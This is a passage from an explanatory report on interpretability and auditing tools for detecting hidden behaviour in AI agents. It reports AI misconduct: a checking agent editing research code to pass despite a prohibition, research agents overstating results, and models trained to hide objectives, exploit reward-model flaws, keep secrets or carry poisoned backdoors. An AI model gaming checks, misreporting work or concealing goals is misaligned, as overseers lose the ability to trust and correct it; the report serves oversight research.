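Most failures came late in the cycle. On the sample of 17 components, all but one of each stronger model's hypotheses followed from what that model, one of three, had observed. The models had more trouble designing tests that could prove a hypothesis wrong and writing test code that ran. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed, often because of mismatched array shapes or misused library functions. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were weaker.

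A weak test can miss a false detail in an explanation. One of HYVE's hypotheses was that the attention head in the letter-counting network reads the marks on earlier letters and works out the running fraction. The plan was to replace the head's output with its average and see whether the answers got worse. The head gives equal attention to all earlier letters, but HYVE produced a description in which it attends mainly to the "x"s. The test couldn't detect this error, because the answers would get worse in either case.

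Khan and colleagues also removed HYVE's testing stage and passed its first hypothesis straight to the final report. The description score fell by 0.07 with Claude and 0.06 with Gemini, but by only 0.01 with GPT-5.4 and Qwen. A reader could hardly tell from the scores alone whether GPT-5.4 had tested its claims.

### An addition circuit in Llama

People designed the benchmark's circuits, which are small, averaging about two components. Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a circuit that arose in ordinary training, one that Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, uses to add three numbers. They chose ten components and worked out each one's role by intervention. Four were decoys, whose activations seem related to the answer although the network doesn't need them.

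Three people rated the explanations. Claude got 8 of the 10 components right and 2 partly right. GPT-5.4 got 6 right, 3 partly right and 1 wrong. Gemini, which had the best scores for descriptions and tasks on the benchmark, got 1 right, 2 partly right and 7 wrong. It often treated a component as a cause because the component's output favoured the right answer. The MLP in the last layer shows why this is a mistake. Its output favours the correct sum more strongly than that of any other MLP tested, but the network still gets 99% of the sums right with it switched off. If B had chosen an inspector by its benchmark score, it might well have chosen the one that did worst on a real network.

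One attention head attends mostly to the third number, so HYVE, running on Claude, first proposed that it was the main carrier of that number. Switching the head off didn't reduce accuracy, so HYVE rejected the idea. It then proposed that the head was a backup, and tested this by switching off two stronger heads first. Switching off this head as well made accuracy drop sharply. In Khan and colleagues' own version of the experiment, accuracy fell from 41% to 12%. An inspector that switched off only one component at a time would have dismissed this head as irrelevant.

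Errors also add up over a circuit. If each explanation independently had an 80% chance of being right, roughly Claude's rate here, all ten would be right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

### How far to trust the judges

LLM judges do most of the grading because there are thousands of free-text explanations, too many to compare with the right answers by hand. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each compared HYVE's descriptions with the correct ones and graded them as wrong, partly right or right. Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade so that one lenient judge couldn't raise a score. This also limits the effect of any preference a model has for its own output.

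To check the judges, two graduate students graded some of the same material without knowing which model had written it. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each pass half of all answers, they agree 50% of the time by chance. If they agree 90% of the time, κ = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. For the three-point grades, Khan and colleagues used a version of κ that counts adjacent grades as a smaller disagreement than grades at opposite ends of the scale. The ranges in the table cover two samples, one with outputs from all four models and a larger one from GPT-5.4 and Claude only.

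| What they graded | The two people with each other | LLM judges with the people |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of components | 0.80–0.83 | 0.75–0.76 |
| Overall task | 0.96 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Soundness of test plans | 0.37–0.46 | 0.44–0.48 |

The judges did well on the first two rows, where they were given the correct answer. A's trading agent has no such answer key. B could instead ask a judge whether the inspector's experiments justify its conclusions, but that question is closest to the bottom row, where even the two people often disagreed. Khan and colleagues decided not to make that row an official measure of the benchmark.

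### Grading against published circuits

Naturally trained networks have no answer key, so the obvious substitute is human researchers' published findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used published findings on six circuits to evaluate their own agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1.

| Task | Network | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|
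| Name the recipient: "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Continue "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 |
| Complete a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 |
| Recall the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 |
| Recall which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

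For each component, the agent got 20 prompts of the relevant kind. Its tools let it see which earlier tokens an attention head attends to, translate a component's output into the words it makes more likely, and patch activations. In each round, it interpreted the latest results, listed several hypotheses and chose further experiments. On average, it made 14.2 tool calls per component over 4.5 rounds. A final step grouped components with similar functions.

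For example, the agent studied a head in the recipient circuit that attended strongly to the person who wasn't giving anything. It tested whether this depended on the verb, the order of the names or the number of people, and whether it also worked for companies. It concluded that the head picks out a human recipient and promotes that name as the next word. This is close to the published account, which calls the head a "name mover".

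GPT-5, as judge, then matched each explanation to one of the circuit's published roles. A separate measure, which needed no judge, compared the agent's groups of components with the published groups. The agent did fairly well on these measures, though it didn't consistently match the experts.

A much simpler system scored about as well as the agent. Haklay and colleagues ran a fixed set of experiments on each component, gave Claude the results and asked for an explanation in a single pass, with no chance to follow up on anything. Either the agent's extra experiments were of little use, or the grading couldn't detect what they added. Haklay and colleagues found three reasons to doubt the grading.

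#### Disputable answers

Some published explanations are doubtful. Earlier researchers described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent didn't consistently see this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

The circuit for objects in boxes has a similar problem on a larger scale. The original paper classifies 40 heads as fetching the correct object. In a test on 500 examples, only 12 of them attended most to that object in more than half the examples, and one did so in just 2%. An agent that described such a head accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

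#### Grades that ignore the process

The judge sees only the final explanation. The agent wrote new prompts to find where its hypotheses failed, such as one in which a company sends a proposal to a client. The one-shot system couldn't do this, but the two got the same grade if they gave the same explanation. The grade is therefore a poor guide to which explanation would be correct for new inputs, and B would be relying on the explanation for those inputs.

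#### Recall of published results

Claude may have already read the published answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the recipient circuit in GPT-2 Small, without experiments or web access, it named all three main name-mover heads by layer and number, along with most of the other heads. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never said it recognised the task and mostly avoided the paper's terminology, so the recall was easy to miss. For the boxes circuit, Claude denied knowing the paper but still guessed a mechanism much like the published one. HYVE's benchmark leaves out the recipient circuit because models can recall it.

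To find out whether the systems were using their experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They shuffled the numbers in each result and blended the shuffled version with the real one:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Suppose a head gives three tokens attention of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and shuffling moves the 0.8 to the second token. The system receives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 when α = 0.5, and only the shuffled numbers when α = 1. A system that answered only from memory would do equally well at every value of α.

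On the recipient circuit, both systems did clearly worse once α exceeded 0.7, so memory can't fully explain their scores. Below 0.7, they hardly got worse. They may have remembered the answer, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise, especially over several prompts, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't measure how well the agent would have interpreted the same evidence if it had never read the paper. An inspector of A's agent would be in that position, because nobody has published that agent's circuits.

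### A measure that needs no answer key

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a way to grade the agent's groups of components without relying on published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should make little difference to the network.

An attention head has two separable parts. One, the KQ circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the other, the OV circuit, determines what information it passes on from them. Haklay and colleagues swapped each part between two heads and measured how much the network's next-token probabilities changed. Their distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

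dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If P is the original set, Q is the set after the swap, M is their average and H is entropy (a measure of how spread out probabilities are), then

JSD = H(M) − ½ (H(P) + H(Q))

With entropy in bits, this is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

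For example, suppose the network originally gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. After the KQ swap, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so JSD is about 0.014 and its square root is 0.12. After the OV swap, they are 0.1 and 0.9, so JSD is 0.53 and its square root is 0.73. The distance is (0.12 + 0.73) / 2 ≈ 0.42. These two heads attend to mostly the same tokens but pass on different information.

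Haklay and colleagues averaged the distance between each pair of heads over 40 examples, then used these averages to calculate a silhouette score for each grouping. A head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. For example, a head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4 scores 0.5. The grouping's score is the average over all heads and can range from −1 to 1. A higher score means that heads in the same group are more interchangeable. The results don't include the year circuit.

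| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average | Rank correlation with published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Recipient, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

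The last column shows whether groupings with higher silhouette scores also agreed better with the published ones, which they did in four of the five circuits. Both systems beat random grouping in every circuit, but neither is clearly ahead, so the agent has no clear advantage on this measure either. Results also varied a lot between runs. The agent's best grouping of the acronym heads scored 0.30, well above the published grouping.

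Even the published groups score no higher than 0.21, so the experts' categories only partly match which heads are interchangeable. The score also depends only on how the heads are grouped, not on what the agent wrote about them. An inspector could correctly group five heads in A's agent, wrongly describe their shared job as "checks the delivery date", and get the same score as if the description were right. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

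### Rerunning the research

The process that those grades ignore is open to inspection in another way, because an agent's experiments leave code and data behind. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, which examines interpretability research by running it again. It works through a checklist of yes-or-no items under three headings:

- coherence, such as whether the results support the conclusions
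- reproducibility, such as whether the code runs and gives the reported numbers
- generalisability, such as whether the finding holds in another model or on new data

The agent that repeats the experiments doesn't get to see the original report, so it can't just copy the expected result.

Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 pieces of research. Research agents produced 20 of them, half replicating known results and half pursuing open questions, and the other 10 were human researchers' code repositories with their papers. More than 90% of the pieces had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure.

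Some of the failures would mislead anyone who read only the report. One research agent wrote that its results strongly supported its account of a circuit, but the circuit on its own retained −4.2% of the network's performance, where a complete explanation would be near 100%. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples; the correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. In a third case, disabling the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components.

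Human reviewers, who used the same checklist and also reran the work, found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 that the reviewers had missed. It took less than half an hour to check most of the agents' research and about an hour to check human repositories, while a person took 2.2 hours on average. When Bai and colleagues took away its ability to run code, or gave it only the written report, its agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%.

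Some of the 51 extra problems are probably not real oversights by the reviewers. Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one, while each piece of research had only one human reviewer. Some disagreements were about interpretation, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. But the reviewers, who co-wrote the paper, rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5.

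If every reported problem was genuine, MechEvalAgent found 118 problems and the people found 87. Both found 67 of these, so together they found 138. If the two had missed problems independently, the total would be about 87 × 118 / 67 ≈ 153, which leaves about 15 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because some problems are hard for everyone to find.

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the research code it was checking to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. For B, rerunning an inspector's experiments would catch invented numbers and broken code, but it would leave out any experiment the inspector had left out.

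### What a correct explanation leaves open

If an inspector explained a circuit in A's trading agent and got every component right, B would learn only how the agent produces one behaviour on one kind of input. The name movers in GPT-2, for example, explain how it completes sentences about giving, but not how it handles other sentences.

Similarly, the inspector might correctly explain how the agent reads a delivery date, checks the stock and decides to ship, but that explanation could be true of both a sound agent and an unsound one. The unsound agent might have a second circuit that overrides the first when breaking the agreement is profitable enough, much as the backup head in Llama mattered only after other heads were turned off. B needs to know that no such override exists, and an explanation of the shipping circuit doesn't establish that.

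An agent that starts from B's question instead of a ready-made circuit could help. *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, describes a system that answers questions in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features. It works on an attribution graph, a map of the features active during a computation and how they affect one another. It matched or outperformed methods without the graph on three tasks, including extracting a secret that a model had learned to keep. B could ask such a system whether the expected profit from a breach affects the decision to deliver, though the answer would depend on which deals the system examined.

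How well the inspector would have to choose those deals follows from the numbers in the trade. Let c be the share of unsound agents whose fault shows up on at least one deal that the inspector examines. Assume that it always catches these. It still passes 95% of the rest, which look just like sound agents on those deals. Its miss rate is then

0.95 × (1 − c)

B relies on a pass only if the miss rate is at most about 0.41, so c has to be at least 0.57. To reach the 20% miss rate B assumed at the start, c would have to be about 0.79. Both values of c assume flawless explanations, and they would be higher with an inspector as error-prone as HYVE. B can't easily measure c for agents like A's, because it would need a collection of such agents that it already knew to be unsound.

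## Models that translate activations or weights into words

The agents that study circuits answer a question about a network by running many small experiments on it. Another kind of inspector takes the network's activations and a question in plain language as input, and answers directly. B could give it the activations of A's trading agent during a negotiation and ask whether the agent will deliver.

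### Training a model to read activations

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the task of answering questions about a network's activations and a way to train a model to do it. They fine-tuned (further trained) a language model on activations from a target network, each set paired with a question and the correct answer. They call the resulting model a decoder.

Nobody can look up what an activation means, so a commercial language model supplies the right answers for training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that this model writes a prompt that gives the target some attribute, then writes questions and answers about that attribute. For example, a system prompt (the operator's instructions to a chatbot) might tell the target to talk like a pirate. In some training examples, the decoder gets only the activations from the user's message that follows, so to answer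 "What is the assistant's tone?", it has to find traces that the instruction left in them.

Pan and colleagues used their decoder to extract facts from activations and to uncover hidden system prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists generalisation to other material as a weakness. B should worry about this, because every right answer in the decoder's training data is something stated in a prompt to the target. If A's agent is willing to break agreements, that willingness probably came from the agent's own training, and no prompt will mention it.

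### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested whether more varied training would help a decoder find things that no prompt mentions. Their oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation vector (the list of activations at one token in one layer). If h is the oracle's own activation vector at a placeholder and v is the vector from the target, the oracle replaces h with

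h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. For h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), this gives h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The formula keeps the direction of v but scales it to the length of h, so the oracle can handle vectors of very different sizes.

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about system prompts, from the LatentQA data
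- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predictions of the words just before or after the tokens that the activations came from

The predictions need no labels, so any text can be used for training. For a model with 8 billion weights, the full training took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle was trained only on the original Gemma, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow hidden coded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. However, having such models continue a text that begins "The secret is", a black-box method, also works well. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on only two of the three kinds of secret.

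Another test used models fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous tips on extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after this fine-tuning, and an auditing agent used the oracle's answer to guess what had changed. Its guesses averaged 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning without noticing anything wrong with the model. A higher grade may not have been possible, because most of the models behaved normally on other subjects. Still, B would gain little from learning only that A's agent had extra training on delivery contracts.

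An oracle can also get answers right by using the target's activations to reconstruct the text it was reading, then answering from that text alone. Researchers call this text inversion. Suppose A's agent is reading the sentence "we will ship by Friday". An oracle that recovers the sentence could report that the agent will ship by Friday, and it would report the same for a sound agent and an unsound one.

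To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people. They gave each model only the words "My name is" followed by a name, then asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. So the oracles do read some information that isn't in the text, though not reliably. The low scores may be partly due to the models themselves, which answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

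The oracle also tends to answer even when it has little information, because its training didn't teach it to express doubt. B needs a probability, and this oracle's confident answers are a poor basis for estimating one.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the LatentQA data and the prediction task. It proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers, text generated by the target, and a stronger injection than the formula above produces. According to the paper, the largest gains will probably come from a better prediction task, if someone can find one.

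### Tracing an answer through 16 concepts

With either of these designs, B gets an answer but can't see what it is based on. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) addressed this by putting a bottleneck between the activations and the model that answers.

The encoder takes activations from one layer of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 4,096 activations per token in that layer. It measures how strongly they express each of 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, then keeps the 16 strongest for each token and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small set of added weights, receives the question and those concepts but never the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

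Huang, Choi and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. Each training passage had three parts of 16 tokens. Llama read the first two parts, the encoder compressed the activations from the middle part, and the decoder had to predict the last part. This trained the encoder to keep information that helps predict the text that follows. The researchers then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as the user's marital status.

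A reader who doubts an answer can look up which concepts were active and read a description of each. For example, when Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually says it is protecting the user. Huang, Choi and colleagues asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, and the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of the 50 requests, one of the most active concepts had a description mentioning legal contexts and responsibility. A separate labelling system wrote the descriptions, so the match is some evidence that the decoder wasn't inventing its answer.

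They found stronger support in an arithmetic mistake that Llama often makes, saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When they asked the decoder what Llama was considering besides numbers, it mentioned dates and times about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake, so this explanation, unlike the legal one, is supported by a causal intervention.

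Tracing is laborious because the limit of 16 active concepts applies to each token, so a 20-token message could have 320. Some of the descriptions are also vague or odd. The "legal" concept's description includes full stops and references to future events, so the concept may well be active on many harmless requests too. In one example where Llama took the user to be male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". An active concept also shows only that the decoder had certain information, not that the target acted on it.

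The bottleneck sometimes reduces accuracy as well. Huang, Choi and colleagues tested whether the decoder could detect that Llama was about to give harmful instructions in response to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. When the prompt presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts detected this half the time, while the other methods stayed below 30%. But on a jailbreak in which three characters take turns saying one word each, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

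Removing it also gave the best results in a test where Llama received a large prime number as a "top-secret shortcut" to a homework question. When asked, Llama tended to claim it had used clever mathematics, but the decoder often revealed the shortcut. B might therefore have to choose between an answer it can trace and one that is more likely to be right.

### Reading weights as text

A network has activations only while it is processing an input, so all these inspectors depend on someone choosing the right inputs. Its weights exist even when it isn't running. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a November 2026 blog post by Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT, claims that frontier language models can read and edit weights presented as text. The Breakout experiments of Goworek and colleagues were a replication of that work.

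The networks in the post are small. The game-playing ones have about 20,000 weights, a network that plays Go has around 1.5 million, and the largest that the post reports editing, the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 0.8 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, they are thousands of times smaller than GPT-6 Astra, which did most of the reading and editing. If that is true even of Qwen, the Breakout network is tens of millions of times smaller than Astra, because it is about 39,000 times smaller than Qwen.

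Astra can extract some information from such weights. In the replication, it named the right game for each of four networks in all three runs, and did no better than chance after Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights. But each weight in the first layer corresponds to a known square of the game board and a known type of object, and a person can see much the same layout in a simple heatmap of that layer.

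The post reports that Astra raised Qwen's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing its weights. *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report on the Chinese news site IT之家, explains that Qwen often got stuck repeating itself until it ran out of space. Astra found a pattern behind the repetition in two layers and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. It could run Python code and had up to 50 rounds of running Qwen, so it wasn't working from the weights alone. On another small model, which rarely gets stuck, the same approach raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best, because the edit reduces repetition and doesn't add mathematical ability.

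One experiment in the post comes closer to B's question. Ahmed recounts that the inspecting model had to identify which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. The inspecting model couldn't do this from the weights alone, but it succeeded once it could see which tokens the models attended to.

Goworek and colleagues' audits had similar limits. Besides the model they poisoned throughout its training, they made a second by briefly training a clean model on poisoned text. Astra picked out this second model in 7 of 10 runs, but random guessing would do at least as well 17% of the time. It usually concluded that the model had learned to stop writing early, but the model actually writes gibberish after a trigger word. Astra did better with adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. It identified the malicious adapter of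 a pair in 23 of 32 cases, and random guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. When the malicious adapter acted only after a trigger, Astra did no better than chance.

A little extra training could easily turn a sound trading agent into an unsound one, which would misbehave only on certain deals. Astra did worst under these conditions, and B wouldn't have a clean network for comparison.

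*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests frontier models on 42 tasks involving networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The models could read small networks and write working ones, but they couldn't repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

### Networks that explain themselves

Activation Oracles and concept decoders start as copies of the network they explain. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether starting as a copy gives an explainer an advantage. They fine-tuned several models to explain the same target, using the results of standard interpretability methods as the correct answers.

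In one task, the explainer had to predict how activation patching would change the target's answer. In another, it had to predict how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: B". The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Activation patching | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
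| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

A trained copy of Qwen explained Qwen better than an outside model did, by 10 points in one task and 25 in the other. Without training, Qwen scored about 49 points below the outside model in both tasks.

A third task was to describe what activates a feature. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, the self-explainer also learned faster than Qwen. After training on 0.8% of the features, it had reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen had reached 35%.

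The full results for this task suggest that the explainer doesn't have to be the network it explains. An LLM judge scored the descriptions of features by comparing them with reference descriptions. Whole activation vectors have no reference descriptions, so their score is a simulated correlation like the one used for neurons. Both scores are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features | Whole activation vectors |
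|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with matched activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The predecessor did as well as the target. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worst, but it came close to the target on features after Li and colleagues fitted a conversion from the target's activations to Llama's. They conclude that explainers do better the more their activations resemble the target's.

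### Accuracy against independence

The most accurate inspector of A's agent may be a copy of that agent, but that is also the inspector B has least reason to trust. If the agent has learned to treat some breaches as acceptable, the copy may not report them as breaches. The copy may even have done well on hints partly because the same hints sway both networks.

Suppose that an outside inspector misses the 20% of unsound agents that B assumed, and that a copy would miss only 10% if it never inherited the agent's fault. For a share s of unsound agents, however, the copy does inherit the fault and passes 95% of them, just as it passes sound agents. Its miss rate is then

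0.10(1 − s) + 0.95s = 0.10 + 0.85s

This reaches 20% at s ≈ 0.12, so B should prefer the outsider if copies inherit the fault in more than about 12% of unsound agents. Above 36%, a pass from the copy is no longer enough for B to rely on the promise.

The result for Llama-3-8B suggests that a closely related model can replace the copy, which would make the conflict less severe. Activation Oracles offer further evidence, since they extracted secrets from fine-tuned models after learning only from the original ones. B could therefore ask for an inspector based on A's network as it was before it was trained as a trader. The inspector's activations might be similar enough to the agent's for it to read the agent well, and it would not have gone through any later training that taught the agent to break agreements.

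This only helps if A hands over the genuine earlier version and that version didn't already have the fault. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their fine-tuned models each differed from the original in a few narrow ways, whereas realistic training changes much more. The secret-keeping models had learned to keep a word out of their replies, but not to disguise their activations.

Li and colleagues warn that an AI system could become better at deception if it understood its own workings better. They advise checking self-explanations against experiments when the stakes are high. This is easy when the explainer predicts the result of an intervention, because anyone with access to the network can run the intervention and compare. It is much harder to check a claim that the agent intends to deliver.

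## Agents that search a whole model for hidden behaviour

Company B needs to know whether any situation would make A's trading agent break the agreement, but it doesn't need a description of everything inside the agent. This is a search problem. Finding one such situation would answer the question, but nobody knows where to look or whether one exists.

Researchers use auditing games to test how well auditors find hidden behaviour. A red team trains a hidden behaviour into a model. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is then investigate the model and report what they think is wrong. The red team can grade the reports because it knows the answer.

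### Four human teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Chatbot training often uses a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's replies. A red team invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The team used made-up documents to teach Haiku that reward models have these flaws, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

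The finished model also exploited flaws outside those 47. The behaviours have nothing in common except that the model believes they earn high scores, so the red team concluded that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. The red team also trained it never to admit having this objective.

Four teams investigated the model. After a period of open exploration, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. Three teams succeeded, and their breakthrough was finding the few training documents that describe the flaws. The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed.

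One researcher on the best team found those documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a prompt about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features of a sparse autoencoder until one led to the documents. Searching the training data for text similar to the prompt worked equally well, so finding the documents did not require access to the model's activations.

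Features did help in a harder case, where the model puts chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the data for similar text only turns up more recipes, but the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model flaws. Anthropic switched these features on and off and confirmed that they cause the model to add the chocolate.

This suggests that A's weights may not be enough and that B should ask for the training data too. Even with that data, there may be no small set of documents that explains why the agent breaks agreements. Four teams are too few for firm conclusions about which methods work best.

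### Agents in place of the teams

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can run an AI agent on the same game repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts. In July 2025 Anthropic introduced three auditing agents and tested them on models with planted behaviours.

The investigator played the same game as the human teams, with tools for chatting, searching training data and reading features. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often lost because it fixated on an early idea. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43). If "many" means more than four, either the runs tended to make the same mistakes or pooling lost some correct answers. Anthropic used this game while developing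 the investigator, so both rates may overstate how well it would do on other models.

A second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This task is closer to B's problem, since B can say exactly what behaviour it is worried about. But the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, and breaking a promise only on unusually tempting deals, as a trading agent might, is probably that kind of behaviour.

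The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour of any kind. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single planted objective can't show which ones work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with a hidden behaviour. They trained each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation. Others depend on the situation, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

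The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the assistant showed the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the document-trained models then confessed to the behaviour about 51% of the time on test prompts, and the transcript-trained ones about 9%. The team therefore trained the models to conceal it, using a weaker or a stronger version of the training. The weaker version used conversations with the confessions edited out. The stronger version also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and reduced confessions to 1 or 2%.

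The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if an LLM judge found the right answer among them. The agent investigated each target model 16 times in each of 13 configurations, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

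| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% with a helper model |
| User sampling: the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% with a helper model |
| Prefilling: the target's reply has to start with chosen words | 51.6% with a helper model |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
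| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, a red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and ran the target on all of them. Without it, the investigator had to write its own inputs.

User sampling works because concealment training mostly covers what a model says as the assistant. For example, the model that praises Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then sent the model such messages and noticed the special treatment. It identified this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the white-box tools helped. B could do the same by having A's agent write its trading partners' messages, which might resemble the deals on which the agent learned to misbehave.

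Results differed widely between training methods, which the averages don't show. Text completion with a helper model succeeded on 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with weaker concealment training and 82.6% with stronger. Since the benchmark has equal numbers of each type, the tool's overall 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on transcript-trained models. On transcript-trained models with stronger concealment training, no tool improved on plain chatting by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 made the investigator perform worse.

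The five white-box tools, which included features, activation oracles and honesty steering, raised the success rate on average from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with weaker concealment training. They made little difference on transcript-trained models with weaker concealment training, where the rate rose from 33.5% to 34.4%. With stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones.

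### Why good evidence often didn't help the investigator

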